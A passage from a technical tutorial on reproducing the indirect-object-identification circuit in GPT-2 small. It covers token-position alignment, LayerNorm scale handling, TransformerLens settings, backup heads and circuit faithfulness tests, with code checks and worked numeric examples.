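Padding has a similar effect. When sentences in a batch differ in length, the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If a 14-token sentence is in a batch with a 20-token one, padding on the left moves its S2 from index 9 to index 15, while END stays at index −1. Padding on the right leaves S2 at index 9, but index −1 selects a padding token.

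According to a code comment in arena-in-12-weeks, TransformerLens pads on the left, so index −1 always selects END. The eight sentences in that code all have the same length, so it works with padding on either side. A student who copies it for all 15 templates should print `model.tokenizer.padding_side` first. With left padding, the model must also ignore the padding and count positions from the first real token. The student can test this by running a short sentence alone and in the padded batch, then comparing the logits at END.

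Programs usually reuse GPT-2's end-of-text token for padding, and TransformerLens also uses it as the start marker. Code that looks for the first end-of-text token to find where the sentence ends will stop at the start marker.

Names of more than one token can also shift the positions to be patched. If the indirect object has two tokens and comes first, S1, S2 and END all move one position later. If the repeated name has two tokens, the token after the start of S1 is the second token of the name instead of "went". The logit difference also becomes harder to interpret, because it compares only the first tokens of the names. The published word lists contain only single-token names, so these problems arise when students add their own. Students can avoid them by tokenizing each name with a leading space, as it appears in the sentence, and keeping only those that give one token.

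Even with one-token names, S1 moves when the names change order. In "When Mary and John went", where John is the repeated name, S1+1 is "went" at index 4. In "When John and Mary went", with John still repeated, it is "and" at index 2. S2 and END don't move, so a program with fixed indices can patch the right positions in the value experiment and the wrong ones in the key experiment. If head 4.11 scores −0.4 at S1+1 and 0 at the wrong token (invented numbers), a batch with equal numbers of both orders averages −0.2, so the right heads still stand out in the map, but at half their true strength.

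### Counterfactuals that don't line up

Patching copies an activation from one sentence into another, so each index has to refer to the same role in both. If the counterfactual has an extra word before the third name, such as "the big store" instead of "the store", index 9 is "John" in the original but the comma in the counterfactual. The program then inserts the sender's output at the comma into the residual stream at the name. This will probably damage the model's performance, and the student may mistake the damage for evidence that the head matters.

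*Beyond Patching* (2026) states the general requirement that the two prompts differ only in the feature under study and have the same surface form, length and tokenization. Otherwise, the difference between their activations also reflects incidental differences in wording.

Looking up positions separately in each prompt solves part of the problem. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) does this for END, S1, S2 and IO in its IOI experiments. But a longer sentence can also change the signal. Wang and colleagues found that patching S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57) when the distance between S1 and S2 stayed the same. Their test doesn't cover an extra word between S1 and S2, which changes that distance.

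Rows can also be misaligned. If the student shuffles or filters the original prompts but not the counterfactuals, row 7 of one list may come from a different template than row 7 of the other. Every sentence is still correct on its own, so reading the two lists separately won't reveal the mistake.

### Print the tokens

The best single check is to decode the token at every index the program uses, in both prompts:

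```python
positions = {"IO": io, "S1": s1, "S1+1": s1 + 1, "S2": s2, "END": end}

for role, p in positions.items():
    for i in range(10):
        a = model.tokenizer.decode(orig_tokens[i, p[i]])
        b = model.tokenizer.decode(new_tokens[i, p[i]])
        print(role, repr(a), repr(b))
```

For the example pair, the S2 line should read "John" and "Steven", and the S1+1 line should read "went" twice. The tokens must be the ones the model receives, including any start marker and padding. Ten rows usually include both name orders and several templates. Printing the sentences is a weaker check. The table in *attribution_path_patch.py* shows each sentence beside its subject and indirect object, but the script takes those names from stored token numbers instead of looking them up by position, so the table would look right even if every position were off by one.

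You can check the whole batch with two comparisons. In each original prompt, the token at S1 must match the token at S2. Each original and its counterfactual must differ only at the positions of the three names, or at fewer if a random name happens to match the one it replaces. If they differ at more than three positions, the words don't line up.

Decoding can't detect the `z[:, pos]` mistake, because the listed positions are correct but the program applies them to the wrong rows. To catch it, the student can run a single template with one name order, save each sentence's score, and then run the same sentences in a mixed batch. Each sentence's score should match between the two runs, within rounding error. This test also catches padding mistakes.

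A third check is to patch the sender only at S2, then at every position, while inserting the receiver's values only at S2 both times. The two scores must match. If the first is exactly zero and the second isn't, the sender's index and the receiver's index point to different tokens. The check won't reveal an error if both indices point to the same wrong token, such as the comma. If the student also inserts the values at every position, the score may change, and the size of the change indicates how much the other positions matter.

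### What ignoring position costs

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares which positions seven earlier studies patched. Three patched specific tokens, three patched all tokens, and one patched specific tokens to find its circuit but all tokens to test it.

Programs that search for circuits automatically often give each edge a single score for the whole sentence. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured how much this changes the results for IOI in GPT-2 small. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input.

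Adding up scores over positions can go wrong in two ways. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5, so it looks unimportant. An edge that scores 10 at each of 15 positions totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single position. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges with and without each problem and compared the top 1%. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges on that list, and the accumulation of small scores changed 17.5%. Using the same ranking method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference.

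These percentages measure disagreement between rankings of estimated scores, so the effect on a path patching map could be larger or smaller. They still suggest that positions matter enough on this task to change which connections a researcher would report.

Haklay and colleagues propose a method that scores every connection separately at each position. For attention, it calculates how a head's output at one position would change if a single key, value or query took its counterfactual value. This is slightly finer than the experiments at S2 and S1+1. When a student inserts a new value at S2, it affects the head's output at every later position that attends to S2, whereas the proposed method scores each of those positions separately.

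The resulting circuits matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every position, even if the model needs it at only one.

Averaging scores by position across sentences of different lengths requires a common structure. The five named positions in IOI provide one, and Haklay and colleagues generalize the idea to labeled spans of one or more tokens. The choice of spans matters, at least for small circuits. In a task about years, one set of spans separated the first two digits of a year from the last two, while another, proposed by a language model, put all four digits in a single span. Small circuits matched the full model less well with the single span, though its results improved as the circuits grew. The spans must also come in the same order in every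 sentence. In a batch with both name orders, IO comes before S1 in some sentences and after it in others, so a student would have to analyze the two orders separately.

Leaving positions out also limits what a study can conclude. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) compared the circuits that Pythia models use to copy rare and common tokens, and found no reliable evidence that they compute different things. They defined the circuits by connections between components, without positions, so their result doesn't rule out differences at particular tokens. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used the position-aware method because its models had to compare separate parts of the text, such as a premise and a hypothesis.

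*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* searches over 144 heads at each of four positions (END, IO, S1 and S2), for 576 candidates. It leaves out S1+1, where heads 2.2 and 4.11 supply the induction heads' keys, so the search can't select either head at that position.

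## LayerNorm: recomputing or freezing the scale

Even when a path patching program freezes every head and MLP, it recomputes the LayerNorm scale after a patch unless the student freezes that too. Direct logit attribution, which projects a head's output onto the answer direction, normally holds the scale fixed, so the two methods can give very different numbers for the same head.

### The formula and an example with four numbers

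Written out in full, the LayerNorm of a vector *x* with mean *m* is

LN(*x*) = γ × (*x* − *m*) / *s* + β, where *s* = √(average of (*x* − *m*)² + ε)

γ and β are the learned rescaling and shift, each with one number per entry, and ε is a tiny constant (0.00001 in GPT-2) that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each layer and one before the unembedding.

Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ act on each component's contribution separately. Only the division by *s* breaks additivity, because *s* depends on the whole vector.

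Suppose the final residual stream at END has only four entries, (3, −3, 1, −1). One head wrote (2, −2, 0, 0) and everything else together wrote (1, −1, 1, −1). The answer direction, which is the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John", is (1, −1, 0, 0). Leaving out γ, β and ε, we can replace the head's output with zero and compute the logit difference in two ways:

| Experiment | Stream | Product with answer direction | Scale | Logit difference |
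|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, −3, 1, −1) | 6 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 2.68 |
| Head removed, scale recomputed | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Head removed, scale frozen | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 |

The head's effect is 0.68 by one method and 1.79 by the other. The rest of the residual stream is the same vector in all three rows, but the smaller LayerNorm scale raises its contribution from 0.89 to 2.00.

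A component can also affect the output through the scale alone. If an MLP wrote (0, 0, 1, −1) as part of the rest, it added nothing along the answer direction, but removing it still lowers the scale to 2.12 and raises the logit difference to 2.83.

LayerNorm therefore makes each component affect almost every later one, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out. But it acts on each position separately, so a change at S2 can't alter the scale at END unless a head carries it there. The exact zeros in the earlier checks therefore still hold.

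### What each choice measures

If we recompute the final LayerNorm's scale, the score is the change in the model's output when the head's output changes. If we freeze the scale, the score is the change in the head's own contribution along the answer direction. In Pearl's terms, freezing adds the scale to the set *Z* of intermediate variables that keep their old values.

When the scale is frozen, the contributions sum to the full logit difference. In the example, the head supplies 1.79 and the rest 0.89, for a total of 2.68. The effects no longer sum to this total when the scale is recomputed. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 0.68, but removing everything else leaves (2, −2, 0, 0), with a scale of 1.41 and a logit difference of 2.83. This is a rise of 0.15, although the part we removed favored "Mary". A student therefore can't turn recomputed effects into percentages of the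 logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula that connects the two choices. If *s* is the original scale and *s*′ the scale after the patch, then

recomputed change = (*s*/*s*′ − 1) × original score + (*s*/*s*′) × frozen change

In the example, this is 1.24 × 2.68 − 2.24 × 1.79 = 3.32 − 4.00 = −0.68. The first term comes from amplifying what was already there.

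The patched logit difference with a recomputed scale is therefore the frozen one multiplied by *s*/*s*′ (0.89 × 2.24 = 2.00), apart from a constant from β. Because *s*/*s*′ is always positive, recomputing or freezing the scale normally doesn't affect which name the model prefers on a given sentence. It can affect whether a component seems to help or hurt. For example, removing the rest of the stream changed the score by +0.15 with a recomputed scale but would change it by −0.89 with a frozen one.

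Wang and colleagues recomputed the scale in their path patching experiments, and they listed the effect of layer norms among the things they didn't understand. When they plotted the name movers' outputs along the direction of each name, they left out the final LayerNorm. They note in a footnote that the plotted values are therefore not properly scaled, but that more complicated approximations gave similar correlations. The plot still supports their point that more attention to a name goes with more output in its direction. But its axis isn't in logits, so a student shouldn't compare its values with path patching scores.

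Recomputing and freezing the scale are both legitimate, but it is a mistake to combine them in one circuit diagram. If a student takes one arrow's thickness from direct logit attribution and another's from path patching, two heads that do the same thing could get arrow thicknesses of 1.79 and 0.68. The caption should specify which choice the diagram uses.

The same choice applies when the receiver is a query. In the earlier name mover example, a dot product of 16 gave "Mary" 7.4 times as much attention as "John". If a patch makes the scale in front of that head 9% smaller, the head's query grows by about 10%, ignoring biases, and the ratio rises to 9.0. The sender has sharpened the head's attention even though its output carries no information about either name. A student who wants to exclude this effect has to freeze the scale in front of the receiver as well.

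### An exact check against direct logit attribution

When the MLPs and the final LayerNorm scale are both frozen, path patching from a head to the output must agree exactly with direct logit attribution.

Let *r* be the final residual stream at END in pass B, and let Δ be the sender's output in pass A minus its output in pass B. With all other heads and all MLPs frozen, pass C produces *r* + Δ. If *d* is the answer direction and the scale stays at *s*, the score is

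[LN(*r* + Δ) − LN(*r*)] · *d* = [γ × (Δ − mean of Δ) / *s*] · *d*

The terms in *r* and β cancel, leaving the attribution of the sender's new output minus the attribution of its old one, both divided by the *original* scale. In the example, the attribution falls from 1.79 to 0, so the frozen logit difference also falls by 1.79.

A program can test this without a hook on the scale by computing the final step itself. The code below assumes γ is already part of the unembedding weights. Each tensor has one row of 768 numbers per sentence, all taken at END, and `direction` holds the answer direction for each sentence's pair of names.

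```python
def scale_of(x):
    return (x.var(-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + 1e-5).sqrt()

def project(x, scale):
    x = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
    return (x / scale * direction).sum(-1)

s = scale_of(r)                                        # pass B
frozen = project(r_patched, s) - project(r, s)         # pass C, MLPs frozen
attribution = project(head_new, s) - project(head_orig, s)
assert torch.allclose(frozen, attribution, atol=1e-3)

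recomputed = project(r_patched, scale_of(r_patched)) - project(r, s)
```

`head_new` and `head_orig` are the sender's outputs after the output matrix. The last line gives the recomputed score from the same run, so the student can report both scores.

If the assertion fails for heads in layers 0 to 10 but holds in layer 11, some later heads are probably not frozen. If it fails in layer 11 too, the student can repeat the earlier edge patching check that `r_patched` minus `r` equals Δ. If that check fails, an MLP is still recomputing. If it passes, the two sides of the assertion are using different scales.

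The check can't detect mistakes that affect both numbers in the same way. For example, the numbers still match if `direction` has the two names the wrong way round, or if `head_new` comes from the same wrong head as the patch.

The equality also saves time, because a student who wants the fully frozen map can calculate it for all 144 heads from passes A and B, without running pass C. Pass C is still necessary if the student wants to recompute the MLPs, as Wang and colleagues did.

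### Mistakes with the scale

Some students multiply the patched residual stream by the unembedding without applying LayerNorm. In the example, the score goes from 6 to 2, a change of −4. Without the division, every frozen score is too large by a factor of *s*. If *s* is similar across sentences, the map keeps its pattern and only the numbers on the color bar are wrong.

If doubling the inserted vector changes the logits, the vector is bypassing the LayerNorm, which would otherwise divide out the factor of 2.

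The opposite mistake is to save a vector after LayerNorm and insert it before LayerNorm, so that the model normalizes it twice. At the end of the network, whether this changes the result can depend on a library setting. If the library has folded γ and β into the next layer's weights, the normalized vector already has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and normalizing it again changes nothing. With the original weights, the model applies γ and β twice and the logits change.

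Double normalization does more damage in the middle of the network. Suppose the stream is (3, −3, 1, −1) and a later component adds (0, 0, 2, −2), giving (3, −3, 3, −3). After the final LayerNorm, the logit difference is 2. If the student inserts the normalized stream instead, roughly (1.34, −1.34, 0.45, −0.45), the same addition gives a logit difference of 1.36. The next component still reads the right input, but everything added later is too large relative to the stream.

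A related problem can arise with Tuned Lens, a tool that reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers. The tool applies the final layer norm itself, so the example in its documentation loads GPT-2 with LayerNorm folding switched off.

Taking the scale from the wrong run is harder to notice. In an invented example, a head's output has a dot product of 4 with the answer direction in both passes, but the scale is 2 in pass B and 2.5 in pass A. If the student divides each output by its own run's scale, the attribution falls from 2 in pass B to 1.6 in pass A, and the head seems to have changed when it hasn't.

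Taking the scale from the wrong position can matter even more. Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 models with LayerNorm, the residual stream vector at the first token is typically close to ten times as long as at other tokens. A student who uses the scale from index 0 instead of END could make an attribution in the middle layers almost ten times too small. The first token's vector shrinks again in the final layers, so the error there is smaller and easier to miss.

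Normalizing a head's output by its own standard deviation is wrong at any position. In the example, (2, −2, 0, 0) has a scale of 1.41, which gives an attribution of 2.83, more than the whole model's logit difference. A head that wrote (0.02, −0.02, 0, 0) would also get 2.83. In the resulting map, heads that write almost nothing can look like name movers. The student can catch this error by checking that the attributions of all heads, MLPs, embeddings and bias terms add up to the model's logit difference.

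PyTorch's `std` function divides by 767 instead of 768 by default, which makes the scale 0.07% too large. This shifts a logit difference of 3.56 by about 0.002, which looks like ordinary noise. The same error is easier to see on the four-number example, where it gives 2.32 instead of 2.68, so it helps to run new code on a tiny vector first.

The other mistake is dividing arrays whose shapes don match. Dividing 200 projections of shape 200 by scales of shape 200 by 1 produces a 200-by-200 table, in which every projection is divided by every scale. If the scale varies little, the table's average is close to the right answer, so only the shape reveals the mistake. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* warns that keeping track of indexes and dimensions will be the biggest source of bugs.

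### Library settings that change activations but not predictions

The call to `enable_compatibility_mode` in the first sweep applies four settings. None of them affects the model's predictions, but each changes the numbers that some hooks return.

| Setting | What it does | What hooks return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves γ and β into the weights of the next layer | Normalized vectors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
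| `center_writing_weights` | Subtracts the mean from what each component writes | Residual stream vectors with mean 0 |
| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the unembedding's average over the vocabulary | Logits that all differ from the old ones by the same amount |
| `fold_value_biases` | Moves the value bias into the attention layer's output bias | Values and head outputs without the bias |

Folding works because a linear layer with weights *W* and bias *b* follows the LayerNorm. Writing *n* for the normalized vector before γ and β,

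(γ × *n* + β)*W* + *b* = *n*(γ*W*) + (β*W* + *b*)

where γ*W* multiplies each row of *W* by the matching entry of γ. The library stores the two brackets on the right as the new weights and bias, so queries, keys and values keep their old values. The hook named `hook_normalized` doesn't. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py*, the source code for the unfolded version, the hook is on the LayerNorm's output, which includes γ and β. After folding, the same name refers to *n*, as a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* confirms. A student who caches this activation from one version and inserts it into the other gets no error.

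Centering what components write is harmless because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. Centering the unembedding shifts the logits, but TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains that the log probabilities stay the same, and the logit difference doesn't change either. A student who compares the raw logit of "Mary" with a classmate's may therefore find a large gap that has nothing to do with patching. The value bias can be moved because attention weights add up to 1, so a constant added to every value comes out unchanged whatever the head attends to.

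The default weight processing changed in April 2026. The old loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, folded and centered the weights automatically. The new `TransformerBridge` leaves them unchanged until the program calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, and Larson lists this among the behaviors version 3.0 users need to know about. The old loader still works, but the TransformerLens project page describes it as deprecated.

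If a student updates the loading line in an old notebook without adding that call, and the rest of the code still runs, the logit difference and the path patching map will be right. The attribution map will be wrong, because the code projects head outputs onto unembedding weights that no longer contain γ. If γ were (0.5, 1, 1, 1) in the four-number example, the head's true attribution would be 3/2.24 = 1.34, but the notebook would show 1.79. Seeing the maps disagree, the student may spend hours looking for a bug in the patching code.

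TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore recommends the call for direct logit attribution. It also warns against calling it twice, because the call changes the weights in place and a second call repeats the centering. Rerunning a notebook's setup cell without reloading the model can cause this.

With `no_processing=True`, the call keeps the original weights but still registers the old hook names. A good test is to run the path patching sweep with both the processed and the original weights. The scores should match within rounding. If they don't, some step depends on numbers that don't affect the model's predictions.

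### How much the scale matters in real models

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, in which removing a component changes the output less than its direct contribution would suggest. They found that the final LayerNorm's scale accounts for a noticeable part of it, although they had expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it.

One of their examples is a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They replaced its output over a million tokens of ordinary text and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. This is probably because the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. For another last-layer head, replacing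 the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

Their summary figure across models is about 30%. It measures the LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper's introduction and discussion call it a share of all self-repair. The average covers only the top 2% of tokens, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the unrestricted figures were too extreme to interpret. They recommend treating the average as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

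In the IOI task, if a patch lowers the scale at END by 2%, it raises the existing logit difference of 3.56 by about 0.07, regardless of what the head wrote. That is small next to a name mover's effect, but it could account for a faint cell elsewhere in the map. The change in scale is probably smaller with Wang and colleagues' counterfactual prompts than with zeros, because the replacement comes from a nearly identical sentence. Students can check this by comparing the scales in passes B and C.

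To limit the problem, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros as replacements or freezing LayerNorm during the experiment. They also mention path patching, but it removes this effect only if the program freezes the LayerNorm scale.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed the varying scale from GPT-2 altogether. They replaced *s* with a fixed average in one LayerNorm after another and continued training the model so that it could adapt. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small.

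The model without LayerNorms was compared with the original model and with a control that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText, the training data | Loss on filtered text from The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.790 |
| Control with extra training | 3.013 | 2.811 |
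| Without LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.876 |

The model without LayerNorm was 0.067 worse than the control on the training data and 0.086 worse than the original on the other text. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the gap was about 0.025 on each dataset, and longer training didn't close it.

The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that it isn't essential for comparable performance in these models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because removing LayerNorm did eliminate one of its functions. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons" that change the length of the residual stream, and therefore the LayerNorm scale. This makes all the logits more or less spread out, with little effect on which token the model predicts.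 In GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm, switching off the three strongest confidence neurons no longer affected the loss, and the model was overconfident. In the original model, direct logit attribution would attribute almost nothing to such a neuron, even though it affects the size of the logit difference.

With a fixed scale, direct logit attribution is exact. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the true effect of deleting each head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the scale. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small, and by 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

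The 49% covers all heads on general text, with outputs replaced by zero, and concerns the logit of a single token, so it isn't the error in an IOI map. A change in scale also affects the part of that logit shared by all tokens, which cancels when one name's logit is subtracted from the other's.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, more accurate. An improvement had seemed likely because Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for the method. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts by patching the residual stream before each layer. Without LayerNorm, the total error per layer was on average 0.026 larger than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so there was no clear difference. They attribute the remaining error to other nonlinear steps, such as the attention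 softmax and the MLPs.

A student could repeat the path patching sweep on the model without LayerNorm to see how much of a map depends on the scale. With the MLPs frozen, the equality with direct logit attribution holds there without special treatment of the final step. But the extra training also changed the weights, and Baroni and colleagues caution that the internals are similar but not identical to the original's. The control model is therefore the fairer comparison. Some newer methods wouldn't simplify this experiment. The one in *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026), for example, keeps the final normalization by default, which is the one that matters for a head's direct effect on the output.

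The code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* loads the modified model's weights into TransformerLens and then replaces every LayerNorm with a step that does nothing. A student who skips the replacement gets a model that still normalizes, even though its weights were trained for a fixed scale. In the doubling test, doubling the final residual stream should now double the logit difference, apart from the bias. If the logit difference doesn't change, the final LayerNorm is still active.

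## Backup heads and the test of a finished circuit diagram

By this stage a student can diagram the whole route from the previous token heads to the name movers. A natural test of the diagram is to disable a part that should be essential, such as the three name movers, which write most of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three (replacing their outputs with averages) lowers the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56.

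The small drop here is real, but a student who sees it will probably suspect the hook, since a hook that misses its target gives a similar number.

### The heads that take over

To find what was producing the answer, Wang and colleagues repeated the first path patching sweep with the name movers knocked out. Heads that had barely helped before were now the main contributors. Head 11.10 lowered the logit difference less than usual, and head 10.7, which normally lowers it, now raised it.

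From the heads that helped after the knockout, they kept eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. They say that they chose this cutoff arbitrarily. They call the eight heads backup name movers, although the heads behave quite differently from one another before the knockout:

| Heads | Normal behavior |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much like name movers |
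| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and mostly copies the repeated name |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2 and writes against it (the paper's main text has it copying S2) |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't change their behavior when another head fails, although the word "backup" suggests that they do. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so they never read the outputs of any of the three. The knockout can change only how much effect their outputs have later, through the MLPs and the LayerNorm scale. The other six backup heads can respond to the missing outputs.

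Nobody has fully explained why the takeover happens. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as a cause, since this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Rushing and Nanda describe a mechanism that doesn't require backup components. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This fits the weaker effect of the negative name movers, which have less of "Mary" to suppress once the name movers are gone. It doesn't by itself explain why head 10.7 changes sign.

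Rushing and Nanda also caution that a knockout puts the model into states that real prompts may never produce. An apparent repair may therefore be a side effect of the intervention, like the part of self-repair that comes from the LayerNorm scale.

### Compensation or a dead hook

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head's contribution falls by 0.5 but the output falls by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3. Students can use the same comparison to test their hook by running the knockout twice, once with all later components recomputed and once with all other heads frozen at their original values.

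| Explanation | Drop when later heads recompute | Drop when the other heads are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads compensate | Small | Large |
| The hook did nothing | Exactly 0 | Exactly 0 |
| The heads don't matter | Small | Small |

For the three name movers, the second drop should be large, because these heads had the strongest helpful effects in the first sweep.

The student can also cache the head outputs during the knockout. At END, the name movers' outputs must equal the averages. The outputs of the other ten heads in layer 9 must stay exactly the same, while the output of 10.10 should change. If the name movers' outputs have changed at S2 but not at END, the hook works but is applied at the wrong position.

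A working hook can also insert the wrong averages. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template. If the student averages over the original IOI sentences instead, the knockout doesn't remove anything those sentences have in common.

This matters most for the S-inhibition heads. If all the sentences come from one template with one name order, the first mention of the repeated name is always in the same place. The average output of an S-inhibition head then still carries the position signal and loses only the name signal. According to the earlier formula for the two signals, the logit difference would stay at around 2.3, and the student might look for backup S-inhibition heads to explain why the model still works.

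Averaging across templates mixes grammatical roles, because index 10 is a name in one template and "and" in another. The knockout then removes more than the task information. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. The original work used about seven per template, few enough for the average to keep traces of particular names.

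Compensation can't affect the first path patching sweep, where the other heads are frozen. It can lower scores in the later experiments, because pass D recomputes everything after the receiver. Rushing and Nanda think this is usually tolerable when the goal is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and compensation is typically incomplete. They expect mistakes mainly with borderline heads. But in their experiments on ordinary text, the amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

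### Three criteria for a circuit

If a model can still work without its name movers, a circuit diagram can score well even when it omits important heads. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit in three ways.

Let F(*C*) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit *C* is knocked out, and let F(*M*) be the full model's average logit difference.

- **Faithfulness** requires F(*C*) to be close to F(*M*).
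- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay close when they lose the same heads. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, F(*C* without *K*) should be close to F(*M* without *K*).
- **Minimality** requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head *v*, there must be a set *K* of other circuit heads such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well changes the circuit's score noticeably.

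Their example is a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. Suppose the score is 3 when at least one is intact and 0 otherwise.

| Diagram | Score with nothing removed (diagram / model) | Score after removing the first circuit (diagram / model) |
|---|---|---|
| First circuit only | 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| Both circuits | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Both diagrams are perfectly faithful, but the first is incomplete because it leaves out the second circuit, which keeps the model working after the first circuit is removed.

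The example also shows why minimality needs the set *K*. In the diagram with both circuits, removing one head from the first circuit leaves the score at 3 because the second still works, so the head looks useless. If the student removes the second circuit first, removing that head lowers the score from 3 to 0.

The function below calculates F(*C*) using `names`, `rows` and `positions` from the earlier programs. `mean` holds the template averages, expanded to one row per sentence, and `keep` lists each layer's circuit heads with their positions, such as `{9: [(6, "END"), (9, "END")]}`.

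```python
def knock_out(z, hook, layer, keep):
    out = mean[layer].clone()
    for head, role in keep.get(layer, []):
        p = positions[role]
        out[rows, p, head] = z[rows, p, head]      # circuit heads stay active
    return out

def F(keep):
    hooks = [(names[L], partial(knock_out, layer=L, keep=keep)) for L in range(12)]
    return logit_diff(model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks))
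```

A dead hook is especially misleading here because it makes every circuit look perfectly faithful. If nothing gets knocked out, F(*C*) equals F(*M*) whatever the student puts in the circuit. The student can catch this mistake by testing an empty circuit. With every head at its average, no information about the names reaches END, so the score should average close to zero over many sentences. The student can also test the full circuit, where keeping every head at every position must give back the original logits.

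A circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. The published circuit has 26 heads, each active only at particular tokens, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A student who keeps the 26 heads active at every position tests a much larger circuit. Both versions leave all the MLPs running, so a student can't tell from a good score which MLPs the task needs.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

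The published circuit scores 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, retaining 87% of its performance. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit from the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. It has half as many heads as the published circuit, yet its score differs from the full model's by only 0.1.

A student who ranked diagrams by faithfulness would choose the naive circuit, even though it contains none of the backup or negative name movers. Its omissions probably cancel, because leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference and leaving out heads that help lowers it. Removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's own.

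The completeness test separates the two circuits, at least at first. Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, then whole classes of heads, from each circuit and from the model. The full circuit's performance stayed close to the model's every time, but the naive circuit did much worse than the model, which still had its backup heads.

They couldn't test every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they searched for bad cases with a greedy procedure. At each step, they drew a few of the circuit's remaining heads at random, tried removing each one, and kept the removal with the largest effect. They found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The match with the 87% faithfulness figure is a coincidence. In its worst cases, the naive circuit differed from the model by about as much.

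One of the sets contained heads from three classes: 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. Because the sets were mixed like this, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what was missing from the circuit. A student who reproduces the published diagram exactly should expect it to fail this test too.

Every head passed the minimality test, which requires that removing the head change the circuit's score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, in either direction. Removing the third name mover, 9.6, after 9.9 and 10.0 had been removed raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11. Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, passed with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues also chose the set *K* separately for each head, and trying more sets makes the test easier to pass. The student can measure how easy it is by adding a random head from outside the circuit and running the same search for it. If most random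 heads also reach 1%, passing is weak evidence that a head belongs in the circuit.

The paper's numbers, which students may compare with their own, aren't fully consistent. The 0.46 gap implies a circuit score of 3.10, but the appendix on minimality starts from 2.62. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured 3.12 for the circuit and 3.48 for the model.

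### What an average can hide

Faithfulness compares two averages, so a circuit can do far too well on some sentences and far too badly on others and still appear accurate. Here are two invented sentences:

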